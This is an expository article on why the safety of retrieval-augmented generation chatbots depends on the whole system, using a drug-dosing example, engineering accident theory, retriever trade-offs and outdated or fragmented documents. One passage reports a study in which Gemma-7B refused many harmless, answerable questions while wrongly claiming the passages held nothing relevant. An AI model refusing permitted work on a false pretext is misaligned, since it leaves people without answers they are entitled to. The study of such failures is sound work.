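# Retrieval-augmented generation chatbots: safety as a property of the whole system

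## The parts of a RAG chatbot and what it means for one to be safe

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) chatbot answers questions by searching a collection of documents, called its knowledge base, and passing what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The knowledge base may hold a hospital's treatment guidelines, a law firm's files or, as with the British government's GOV.UK Chat, official guidance for the public. The component that searches is called the retriever, and the language model is called the generator. A chatbot without a knowledge base relies only on its parametric knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training, while a RAG chatbot also uses text that its operator has chosen and can replace.

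Operators often adopt retrieval-augmented generation to make answers more reliable, but a well-behaved model and carefully chosen documents do not guarantee safe answers. Safety also depends on how the parts interact with one another and with the person asking. It depends on the definition of "safe" too, because researchers use the word for largely unrelated requirements.

### Where the design came from

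Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and connected this index to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. They then trained BART together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions. Many later systems skip this joint training. For example, the chatbots for German rheumatology patients described in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* use OpenAI's GPT-4o unmodified, and its behaviour is controlled only through retrieved text and written instructions.

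One attraction was that an operator could update the system without retraining it. Lewis and colleagues tested this by asking their system who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed holders between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and date did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. Changing the documents was enough to change the answers, which also means that a chatbot gives outdated answers if its index is not kept current.

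RAG is also useful when a chatbot needs to answer from private documents or cite sources that a reader can check. Both mattered to the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), whose staff wanted to search their own publications. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centre built its system and compares it with Meta AI and ChatGPT on one question, which asked for the steps of a network scan in a particular security guide. The NCCoE chatbot listed the menu items to click and gave a page number, while the other two gave general advice about vulnerability scanning. The developers chose the question themselves, so this example illustrates the benefit of retrieval but doesn't measure it.

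### One question, followed through the system

Lewis and colleagues had already suggested giving such a system a medical index. Suppose a hospital has done so, and a doctor asks, "What dose of saxagliptin for a patient with kidney disease?" Saxagliptin is a tablet for type 2 diabetes. The reference answer in *FDARxBench* (2026), a test set for questions about US drug documents, is 2.5 mg once daily when the patient's eGFR is below 45. The eGFR is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. The test set grades "the standard 5 mg once daily dose regardless of renal function" as wrong. The right answer therefore depends on the patient's eGFR, which the doctor has not given.

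**Indexing.** Before users ask any questions, an indexing program extracts the text of each document, cuts it into passages and stores them. At the NCCoE, the program first splits every file by page, so that each passage keeps its file name, web address and page number. For the German rheumatology chatbots, the cuts follow the guideline's own hierarchy of sections. Where the cuts fall can matter a good deal. If the usual dose of saxagliptin ends up in one passage and the dose for patients with poor kidney function in the next, the retriever may find one without the other. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them at the NCCoE). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.

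**Query handling.** Many systems process the question before they search. Gan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, list recognising the user's intent, rewriting the question and routing it to a suitable source. Systems rewrite questions because people often phrase them poorly for a search engine. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) addresses this problem by breaking a question into sub-questions. The hospital's system might add "renal impairment" and "eGFR" to the doctor's question, and might also fetch the patient's latest eGFR from the medical record.

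*Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of this last step, a system for choosing antibiotics. The system takes in seven liver and kidney values with each patient's admission notes. It also uses rules that clinicians wrote, because language models are often inconsistent in adjusting doses for kidney function. On the records of 98 pneumonia patients from a second hospital, it scored 0.85 out of 1 for drug and dose together, on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous drugs. Its recommendations were compared with regimens that two physicians had settled on, and no patient received treatment on the system's advice.

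**Keyword search.** The retriever now has to rank the passages. Keyword search does so by the words that a passage shares with the question, usually with a formula known as BM25. *MedBioRAG* (2025) gives it in this form:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(D, Q) = \sum_{t \in Q} \mathrm{IDF}(t) \times \mathrm{TF}(t, D)$$

For each term *t* in the question *Q*, the weight IDF is high if few passages contain the term, and TF rises with the number of times passage *D* uses it, corrected for the passage's length. "Saxagliptin" is rare in the hospital's documents, so it gets a high weight, while "patient" gets almost none. Exact matching works well for drug names (*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026) but poorly for synonyms. For example, the words "renal impairment" in a passage add nothing to its score when the question uses "kidney disease".

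In **vector search**, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the retriever ranks passages by how close their vectors are to it, typically by the cosine of the angle between them. "Kidney disease" and "renal impairment" now have similar vectors. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) notes that vector search can do worse on questions that depend on an exact keyword or a negation. A passage about a sister drug of saxagliptin may be very close to the question, and so may one stating that a drug needs no adjustment.

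Neither method wins everywhere. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained vector retriever with BM25, correct answers on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On a fact-checking task, where most claims name a specific person or thing, BM25 was slightly ahead (75.1% against 74.5%). Many systems therefore run both. The chatbot in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, a randomised trial with kidney patients, searches clinical guidelines both ways and then reorders the results by relevance. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) gives a common formula for merging the two ranked lists:

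$$R(d;\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{c + r_{\text{dense}}(d)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{c + r_{\text{sparse}}(d)}$$

The two *r* terms are passage *d*'s ranks in the vector list and the keyword list, α sets the weight of each list, and *c* is a constant that reduces the advantage of the top ranks. With α at 0.5 and *c* at 60, a passage ranked fourth on both lists scores 0.0156, while one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other scores 0.0153. A passage that only one method ranks highly can therefore fall below the cut-off, even if it contains the kidney dose.

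The retriever returns the top *k* passages, where *k* is the cut-off. The NCCoE chatbot uses three. A small *k* risks leaving out the passage that matters, but a larger one does not always help. One of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built did best with ten passages. Booth and colleagues say that when a RAG system cannot answer a question, the cause is usually retrieval, since a generator instructed to use only the retrieved passages cannot supply what they lack.

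**Context and generation.** The system next puts together the context, which is everything the generator reads before it answers. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, use a notation that simplifies to:

$$r = G(i, D_k, q)$$

Here *q* is the doctor's question and *D_k* is the set of retrieved passages, *d*₁ to *d_k*. The instruction *i* comes from the operator and might tell the model to answer only from the documents. *G* is the generator and *r* is the response. A chatbot without retrieval computes *r* = *G*(*i′*, *q*), with a different instruction and no passages.

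The question enters this formula twice, as text for the generator and as the query the retriever uses to select *D_k*, so a doctor who rewords it may change the evidence as well as the request. The model's parametric knowledge is not listed as an input because it is inside *G*, but it still influences answers. The system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of general-knowledge questions for which no retrieved passage held the answer. This is useful in a quiz, but in a hospital it means that a dose can come from the model's memory while the page displays a guideline beside it.

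Generators also differ in how they use the retrieved passages. The NCCoE system drafts an answer from the top passage alone, then gives the model the draft and the next passage so it can revise. If the top passage gives the usual dose of saxagliptin, the draft answer will be 5 mg, and the final answer will be right only if a later passage mentions kidney function and the model corrects the draft.

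**Output check and display.** Before showing an answer, the NCCoE system uses the same language model to check whether the passages support it, and withholds the answer if they do not. Other operators add separate filters, or guardrails, that can block a question or an answer. A check for support compares *r* only with *D_k*, so "5 mg once daily" will pass if the retriever found the usual dose but missed the kidney dose. The doctor sees the answer with links to its sources, and opening one is the last chance to catch the mistake.

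### Three meanings of "safe"

Much research on language models treats a system as safe if it refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help with writing malware or, in the hospital, poisoning someone unnoticed. An and colleagues use this meaning. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models and counted the unsafe responses. They acknowledge that what counts as harmful depends on the setting. Their list of risks includes the unauthorised practice of law, yet a chatbot whose knowledge base consists of statutes may quite properly answer legal questions.

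Clinicians usually worry instead about wrong or incomplete answers to legitimate questions. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, asked four commercial chatbots, none with access to a hospital's own documents, whether the medicines of 100 elderly patients needed adjusting. They scored the possible harm of each answer separately from its quality. For three of the four chatbots, quality fell and possible harm rose as kidney function worsened, so the answers were worst for the patients who most needed an adjustment. The average possible harm stayed in the "mild" range. The answers date from October 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

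Advice can also do harm by omission. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a work on the evaluation of medical AI, includes an altered answer that still endorses the diabetes drug empagliflozin but leaves out the rules for days when the patient is ill. Even if the rest of the advice about the drug is sound, a patient who keeps taking it through a vomiting illness risks ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. *FDARxBench* grades an answer as incorrect if it misses a key contraindication.

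For data protection authorities and security staff, a system is safe if it does not disclose restricted data. The hospital's chatbot would fail this test if it told a visitor another patient's eGFR, even if the number was accurate. Some medical systems are useless without very sensitive details. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) describes one that interprets how a person's genes affect their response to a drug.

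A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Google's small model Gemma-7B gave few unsafe responses in the tests by An and colleagues, with or without retrieval. They then gave the models 445 harmless questions, each with passages that contained the answer. Gemma-7B got 42.5% right and refused 22.2%, often with the incorrect explanation that the passages held nothing relevant. The other ten models got between 63.6% and 77.8% right and refused fewer than 5%. Much of Gemma-7B's good record on harmful requests came from being poor at answering from passages. A doctor who asked such a system for a dose could get no answer or a wrong one.

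The NCCoE chatbot protects well against disclosure. It runs on the centre's own hardware, only trusted users on the internal network can reach it, and no commercial provider sees the questions. These measures don't make its answers accurate, and Booth and colleagues accept that invented answers may still get past the support check. They consider the risk minimal for an internal audience because they assume that expert colleagues will notice such answers. The German rheumatology chatbots have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their developers limited each knowledge base to the latest valid guideline, which is a sensible protection against outdated advice. But patients could type identifying details into the free-text box, and the system stored the conversations without automatic deletion during the study.

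The requirements sometimes conflict. *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists accuracy as a benefit of RAG for privacy compliance, but lists data minimisation, the duty to process no more personal data than necessary, as a risk. In the saxagliptin question, the chatbot needs the patient's eGFR to give the right dose reliably, but once that value is in the context, the hospital has to prevent anyone without a right to the record from extracting it.

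## Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

If the retriever finds only the usual dose of saxagliptin, the hospital's chatbot can tell a doctor the wrong dose without any part failing. Engineers of spacecraft and chemical plants know this kind of accident well. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls it a component interaction accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She contrasts it with a component failure accident, in which a part does not meet its specification.

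### Accidents without a broken part

One of her examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) retell in their handbook for STPA, a method of hazard analysis. The lander slowed down with descent engines, which its software had to shut off as soon as sensitive sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software was not supposed to be running at that stage, but its developers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, the legs and the software had all worked as specified, so making them more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

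In another case, a company had fitted its rental cars in Washington state with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The design was sensible for a car park, and no test on land would have revealed the problem, but on a ferry every parked car moves with its engine off. One day, disabled rental cars brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

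Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that a part meets its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but its safety depends on the rest of the plant. Leveson considers it meaningless to ask whether the valve is safe without knowing what else is in the plant. A system with unreliable parts can also be safe, if their failures leave it in a harmless state. A hospital chatbot with a very poor retriever and a generator that dependably abstains would give few wrong doses, although doctors would soon stop using it.

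Studying the parts of a system separately often works. The weight of an aircraft, for example, is the sum of the weights of its pieces. Leveson and Thomas give four conditions for this approach to work: the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as in the whole, no feedback loops connect them, and analysts can examine their interactions two at a time and combine the results. A RAG chatbot can violate all four. The generator depends on the retriever for its passages. It may handle clean test passages differently from those a real retriever returns. Users reword their questions after a poor answer, which changes the next search. Whether a passage is good enough can depend on the question, the other passages and the operator's instruction all at once.

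In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) similarly argue that most methods for finding harms from AI examine a dataset or a model by itself, and so miss harms that build up from issues that different people each considered minor. They applied STPA to three AI systems, including an early warning system for sepsis in premature babies. None was a RAG chatbot, so their work supports the general approach but does not show how large the interaction effects are in such a chatbot.

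### What "emergent" means here

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, a term philosophers have used for something much stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes the British philosopher C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 that, even in theory, nobody could deduce the characteristic properties of certain wholes from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls this strong emergence and accepts only one clear case of it, consciousness. In what he calls weak emergence, the behaviour of the whole is unexpected but still follows from the facts about the parts.

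The safety of an engineered system doesn't require either of these. An engineer who knew about the noise from the legs and the early start of the software could have predicted the crash on paper. Leveson needs something closer to the sense described in Wimsatt's *Aggregativity* (2022), in which a property is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. Wimsatt attributes this view to most scientists and regards it as compatible with explaining a whole through its parts. The safety of a chemical plant is emergent in this sense because connecting the same valves differently can change it, whereas weight stays the same however the parts are arranged.

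Some of Leveson's wording sounds stronger. She calls emergent properties irreducible, for instance, but her example is the shape of an apple, which she says the apple's cells can eventually explain. Leveson and Thomas also distinguish their approach from complexity theory, which they think is better suited to systems that nobody designed and whose behaviour is very hard to predict, such as the weather or communities. People do design RAG chatbots, and they can change how the parts connect. The language model is a partial exception, because its developers trained it without specifying its response to every passage. An operator therefore has to test the model to learn some of the things a valve maker would put on a data sheet.

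Chalmers objects to the modest sense of "emergence" because properties that a whole has and its parts lack are everywhere. Even filing cabinets and XOR gates have them. (An XOR gate is a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) He is right about the word, but an ordinary property can still be easy to test badly. Someone who knows only one input of an XOR gate cannot tell its output. A generator that relies heavily on the passages it receives raises a similar difficulty, because this reliance helps when the retriever finds the right passage and does damage when it finds a misleading one.

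### Properties that no part can have alone

Several desirable properties of a RAG chatbot depend on how its parts relate to each other. One is **groundedness**, the degree to which the retrieved passages support the claims in an answer. "Saxagliptin, 2.5 mg once daily" is grounded if the retrieved passage gives that dose for patients with reduced kidney function. If the passage is about something else and the generator writes the same words from its parametric knowledge, the answer is ungrounded. Testing the generator without passages or inspecting the documents alone cannot measure groundedness.

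A reader can check an answer against its source only if several parts of the system work together. The indexing program has to keep the page number with each passage, the generator has to attach the right reference to each claim, and the display has to show that reference. The document must also still be where the link points, and the reader must have permission to open it. If a developer at the NCCoE split the files by section instead of by page to improve the search, and dropped the page numbers, the citations would get worse even though the generator and the documents stayed the same.

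**Abstention when evidence is missing** depends on the generator, the question and what the retriever found. A retriever that always returns its top three passages cannot abstain by itself, even when all three are useless. A generator that declined every question would never state an unsupported dose, but it would also decline when the evidence was there. A tester therefore needs both questions that the retrieved passages answer and questions that they don't.

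**Respect for access rights** depends on both the document and the person asking. A patient's kidney specialist may see her eGFR but a visitor may not, so nobody can label the passage as safe to retrieve without saying for whom. The system has to pass the user's identity to the retriever and keep each document's permissions attached to the passages cut from it. If the system omits either step, the generator can't make up for it, because the instruction, passages and question it receives don't identify the user unless the operator adds that information.

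### A better retriever and more wrong answers

Leveson notes that improving one subsystem can make the whole system worse. This could happen in a RAG chatbot. Suppose a hospital compares two retrievers, with the same generator, on 1,000 questions. Retriever A finds sufficient context, meaning passages with enough information to answer, for 80% of them. For the other 20%, it returns plainly irrelevant text, such as the canteen menu, and the generator abstains on 90% of those questions.

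Retriever B is better and finds sufficient context for 88% of questions. When it fails, though, it returns text that is close to what was needed, such as the dose of a related drug, or the usual dose without the one for kidney disease. This text looks like evidence, and the generator abstains on only 40% of these questions. We assume that, with either retriever, the generator always answers when the context is sufficient and gets 2% of those answers wrong, and that every answer it gives on insufficient context is wrong.

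| Outcome per 1,000 questions (rounded) | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 784 | 862 |
| Wrong answers despite sufficient context | 16 | 18 |
| Wrong answers on insufficient context | 20 | 72 |
| Abstentions | 180 | 48 |
| **All wrong answers** | **36 (3.6%)** | **90 (9.0%)** |

The share of wrong answers *W* follows from three quantities:

$$W = s\,e + (1-s)(1-a)$$

Here *s* is the share of questions with sufficient context, *e* is the error rate on those questions, and *a* is the abstention rate on the others. The retriever's developers would measure *s* and report an improvement from 80% to 88%. But *a* depends on the retriever as well as the generator, because different retrievers miss in different ways. If the hospital had measured *a* with irrelevant text only, it would have put 90% into the formula for retriever B and predicted 3.0% wrong answers, a third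 of the real figure.

To match retriever A's 3.6%, retriever B would need a generator that abstained on about 85% of its near misses. If the abstention rate stayed at 40%, retriever B would have to find sufficient context for about 97% of questions. Anyone with the right measurements can calculate this, but *a* has to be measured on retriever B's own misses.

Whether retriever B is worse than A depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with A, it adds about 78 correct answers and about 54 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. If an abstention counts as zero, A is preferable once a wrong answer does about one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A film quiz might reasonably use B. For drug doses, the hospital should keep A or find a generator that handles near misses better. Each wrong answer is a hazard, a system state that can lead to a loss under bad enough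 conditions. The doctor may still catch the error, but a dose for the wrong drug in the same family is harder to spot than one based on an unrelated document.

### A theorem about combined capabilities

In the retriever example the parts were imperfect from the start. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a result about parts that are each completely safe. In the model, a system has a set of capabilities, and rules determine which new capabilities it gains from the ones it has. A rule can require several capabilities at once. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the system can reach from *A* by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and these form the set *F*. A system is safe if it cannot reach any of them:

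$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \varnothing$$

The theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not. The proof uses three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, of which only *f* is forbidden, and a single rule by which *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ cannot apply the rule, but two agents that pool these capabilities can apply it and reach *f*. This cannot happen when every rule requires just one capability, because one of the agents could then have reached *f* alone.

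Spera deliberately keeps the counterexample minimal and acknowledges that the phenomenon is old. Logicians know it from rules with several premises, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless privileges into a dangerous one. The paper adds a formulation for AI agents and a test for whether a group of them is safe. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed.

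The paper's wider claims deserve more caution. Another of its theorems is that capabilities have diminishing returns, with each adding less when more are already present. The three-capability example contradicts this, because adding *u*₂ to an empty system yields one capability, but adding it to a system that already has *u*₁ yields two (*u*₂ and *f*). The main proof doesn't rely on that theorem, and a reader can check the proof by hand.

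Spera also examined 900 records of AI agents using several software tools, and 42.6% of the records contained steps that needed more than one prerequisite. A single team used an automated rule to identify many of these steps, and a replication on two further datasets was still pending. Joint requirements therefore appear to be common, but Spera notes that the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to harm. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method.

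The theorem fits some RAG problems almost exactly. Suppose a hospital gives its porters a chatbot with two lists in the knowledge base. One shows which patient is in which bed, and the other gives infection test results by bed number, so that porters know where to wear gloves. Neither list alone links a name to a result, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would pass both. But if the retriever puts both into one context, the generator can answer "Does Mrs Jones have MRSA?"

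Other RAG problems don't fit the model. It covers what a system can reach, while operators mostly ask how often something happens. Any generator can give a wrong dose, so the model would class it as unsafe even before a retriever was connected, and would not distinguish 3.6% from 9.0%. Spera leaves a full treatment of probabilities to future work.

A RAG chatbot can become dangerous because something is missing. A context with both the usual dose of saxagliptin and the kidney dose supports a safe answer, but the same context without the kidney dose leads to an unsafe answer of 5 mg. Removing a guardrail can also make a system unsafe. The model doesn't capture these cases, because in it removing capabilities never extends what a system can reach, so every part of a safe set is safe. The theorem refutes the rule that safe parts make a safe whole, at least for harms that come from combining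 things, but it does not show how often the rule fails for real chatbots.

### When guarantees for the parts do add up

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that the safety of its parts does carry over to the whole. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) discusses the example of air traffic control. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors that hardly interact, and they strictly limit how one controller hands an aircraft to the next. Ample distance between aircraft leaves time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept these links loose. They were replying to researchers who had cited it as evidence that organisations can run complex, tightly linked systems with very few accidents. Their explanation fits the view of the sociologist Charles Perrow,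 who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and interact in unexpected ways. They still find Perrow too pessimistic, because designers can often loosen the links, though they may have to give up some efficiency or functions.

Software engineers formalize this idea as assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component's output is guaranteed to have a stated property as long as its input meets a stated condition. If each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's condition, the guarantees combine into one for the whole system. A RAG chatbot can come close to this for access rights. If the retriever searches only documents that the user may open, and restricted text cannot enter the context any other way, the generator cannot copy a restricted passage into its answer, however badly it behaves. The operator can establish this without testing the language model.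 Restricting the search would not help with the porters' chatbot, because the porters were allowed to open both lists.

Abstention is harder to guarantee in this way. The hospital could require a generator that abstains on at least 85% of insufficient contexts, which would make retriever B no worse than A. But the generator has to meet that rate on the near misses that B actually returns, and the hospital can only estimate a language model's rate from a sample. New documents may introduce near misses for which the estimate no longer holds.

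It also makes sense to choose the generator carefully before examining interactions. In the invented example, a generator that abstained on 95% of insufficient contexts of either kind would reduce wrong answers to 2.6% with retriever A and 2.4% with retriever B. The better retriever would then also make the system safer, and a component test that included near misses would have identified the better generator. If the generators on the market differ more than the retrievers do, the generator's own record could predict most of the differences in safety between chatbots. An and colleagues found that Gemma-7B gave few unsafe responses with or without retrieval, which is consistent with this, though the finding covers one model and only harmful requests.

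A ranking of generators helps the hospital choose which one to buy, but the hospital must also decide whether an error rate of 3.6% or 9.0% is acceptable on a ward. The original generator produced both error rates, so the hospital could not have predicted from the generator's own test results which one to expect.

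## The knowledge base: outdated, conflicting, restricted and planted documents

The safety of a RAG chatbot's answers depends as much on its documents as on its search. The generator reads only a few passages for each question, so even a knowledge base that is accurate as a whole can mislead it.

### Out-of-date pages that match the question

When someone asked Google "how much does it cost to set up a charity UK", the AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, gave the price as £40 by post or £13 online (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026, *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*). Since 1 February 2026, incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online. Di Tunno and Starr, who work for the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT), say that the government's main page on registering a company was up to date, but that the AI Overview drew on a different GOV.UK page,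 which mentioned charities but which nobody maintained or used.

This explanation is likely but unproven. Both figures are far below the current fees, as one would expect from an old price list. But the text of the post doesn't name or date the old page, or explain how the department traced the figures to it. The post also says that AI systems invent answers, which is another possible cause. The question was also less specific than the post acknowledges. A charity doesn't have to be a company, so the right price depends on the legal form the person has in mind.

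The suggested mechanism is plausible because retrievers rank text by how closely it matches the question. A forgotten page on a narrow subject can match a narrow question better than a well-kept page on the broader subject. GOV.UK had 700,000 pages in February 2024, and people rarely came across the neglected ones before AI systems began searching them. DBT found 150 guidance pages with no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. It redirected them instead of adding an "out of date" banner, because people in its user research had skipped such banners. A RAG system may also miss the banner if it retrieves a passage from lower down the page.

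DBT can only tidy the documents, because Google runs the search. The operator of a RAG chatbot controls both, and can keep old pages out of the index or rank them lower. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested ranking them lower. It compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built a search engine that held both the old and the new versions of the articles. With no adjustment for date, the top five results included an outdated document for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%. Ranking older documents lower cut the share of questions with an outdated document to 49.5%, but it also cut the share with a current one to 70.2%. It also penalises old pages that are still correct, such as a page giving a dose that has not changed in ten years.

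Ouyang and colleagues then selected the passages by hand to test how an outdated one affects the generator. In both columns below, the generator read four passages, one of which held the current answer. The other three were either all distracting (on topic but without an answer) or two distracting and one outdated.

| Generator | Three distracting: correct / wrong | Two distracting, one outdated: correct / wrong |
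|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% / 4.6% | 80.8% / 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% / 5.2% | 68.5% / 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.2% / 4.1% | 53.7% / 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model gave no definite answer. Swapping one passage roughly tripled the largest model's wrong answers, even though the prompt included today's date, the date of each document and an instruction to prefer the newest. Outdated passages are near misses like those the hypothetical retriever B returned, but their effect has been measured.

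The order of the passages also mattered, and its effect differed between models. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.0% right with the newest passage first and 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest first (61.7% against 40.8%). An operator who replaces the generator may therefore have to change how the system sorts its passages. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order. But the NCCoE chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B in April 2025, and it drafts its answer from whichever passage ranks first.

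A document's age is only a rough guide to whether it still applies. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) examines documents that formally override earlier ones, such as court rulings or software patches. In one example, an engineer asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question almost word for word, but the note announcing the patch mentions a "release" and a version number, and ranks 420th out of 2,300 documents.

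Bacellar describes what the search should return instead. Let *A* be the documents that an ordinary search finds. The closure cl(*A*) adds every document that supersedes one of them, and "front" keeps only those that nothing supersedes:

$$C = \mathrm{front}(\mathrm{cl}(A))$$

In the lodash case, *A* contains the warning, the closure adds the patch note, and "front" removes the warning. An ordinary search returns only *A*. A search that returns the top *k* documents will always miss the patch note if *k* or more other documents match the question better.

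Bacellar tested a two-stage search, which first finds the matching document and then looks for others about the same software package, court case or drug. A search passed only if its results led to the right answer and included a replacement for any superseded document they contained. With five results, ordinary vector search passed on 27.0% of questions about security advisories, 17.2% about overruled US Supreme Court decisions and 6.4% about US drug records. The two-stage search passed on 97.5%, 92.6% and 77.4%. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, it wrongly claimed that a patched flaw was unpatched for 39% of questions with the ordinary search and 16% with the two-stage search.

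These gains are large, but they come from a single-author preprint and from records with formal identifiers, which ordinary guidance often lacks. Someone also has to write the rules for which documents supersede others, and those rules can be too broad. One of Bacellar's rules treats a drug recall as overriding the drug's approval, although many recalls cover only certain batches and leave the approval in place.

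Sometimes the user needs an old document. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript. A standard system also retrieves the pages for versions 14 and 16, which look almost the same but can give a different status. Always choosing the newest page would return the wrong one. A hospital lawyer who asks which guideline applied on the day of an operation has the same problem.

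### A rule and its exception in different passages

Even a current document can mislead once an indexing program has cut it up. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compares ways of dividing Germany's civil code, and notes that passages of a fixed length often break off in the middle of a sentence. Cutting at paragraph breaks avoids that, but can still separate a rule from its exception. Take two paragraphs from an invented ward policy:

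> 6.2 Nurses may give the standard dose of the sedative at night without calling a doctor.
>
> 6.3 Paragraph 6.2 does not apply to patients over 75 or to those taking a medicine listed in Table 4.

Suppose each paragraph becomes a separate passage, and a nurse asks, "Can I give Mr Ahmed, who is 80, the sedative tonight without calling a doctor?" Paragraph 6.2 matches the question well. Paragraph 6.3 contains none of the words "nurse", "sedative", "dose" or "doctor", so other passages about sedatives can easily push it below the cut-off. The generator then answers yes and cites 6.2, and the answer passes a check for support.

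When chatbots make errors of this kind, they tend to apply the rule and miss the exception. Drafters usually write the rule out in full and the exception as a reference to it, so the exception loses more of its meaning when it stands alone. Where the rule permits something, as here, the chatbot will tend to be too permissive.

The NCCoE chatbot, which treats each page as a passage, would also have this problem. If 6.2 were the last paragraph on a page, 6.3 would be in a different passage. Overlapping neighbouring passages would help with 6.3 but not with Table 4, which might be 20 pages away. If the table were an image, the chatbot could not use it at all, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge.

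*CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) tested how well retrievers find legal passages that make sense only through a cross-reference. In the paper's illustration, one provision has costs reimbursed "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", and a reader has to look up paragraph 4(1) to learn that these are cases where an officer failed to complete training through his or her own fault. The best method placed the right passage in the top ten for 55% of questions on Danish law and 59% on Polish law. The test set deliberately left out questions that a retriever could answer without the cross-reference, so these figures don't show how often retrieval fails on everyday questions.

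That method came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Before indexing, a language model reads the whole document and writes a short note to precede each passage. For 6.3 it might write, "Exceptions to the rule that nurses may give the sedative without calling a doctor." Jalocha and Michelsen report that in Anthropic's own tests, these notes cut failures in the top 20 results by 35%, or by 67% when combined with keyword search and a final reordering. On the legal questions, they trace most of the remaining failures to the model that wrote the notes, not to the retriever. A vague or mistaken note stays in the index and affects every later search.

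*Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) instead uses fixed rules for a United Nations vehicle regulation. A program detects references to other sections and tables, and attaches the cited text to the passage that cites it. This would give 6.3 the context it lacks, but the retriever would still have to find 6.3. Paragraph 6.2 doesn't mention its exception, so to attach 6.3 to 6.2, the program would also have to follow references backwards, from the cited paragraph to the one that cites it.

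The way documents are split into passages probably affects the final answer more for some documents than for others. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) cites a clinical comparison by Gomez-Cabello and colleagues in which 50% of answers were at least somewhat accurate with fixed-length passages, compared with 87% when the splits adapted to the text. If differences of that size are common, an operator could gain more from splitting the documents differently than from buying a better model.

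### Two sound documents that disagree

Suppose a hospital's kidney unit tells staff to stop a certain drug two days before a scan, while its radiology department says one day. Both policies are current and have an owner. A doctor who asks about "preparing for a scan" uses radiology's words and may get only radiology's passages. A colleague who asks about "a kidney patient having a scan" may get only the kidney unit's. Each receives a cited, grounded answer, and neither learns that the other policy exists. If the system retrieves only the top three passages, three similar paragraphs from one department are enough to exclude the other's policy.

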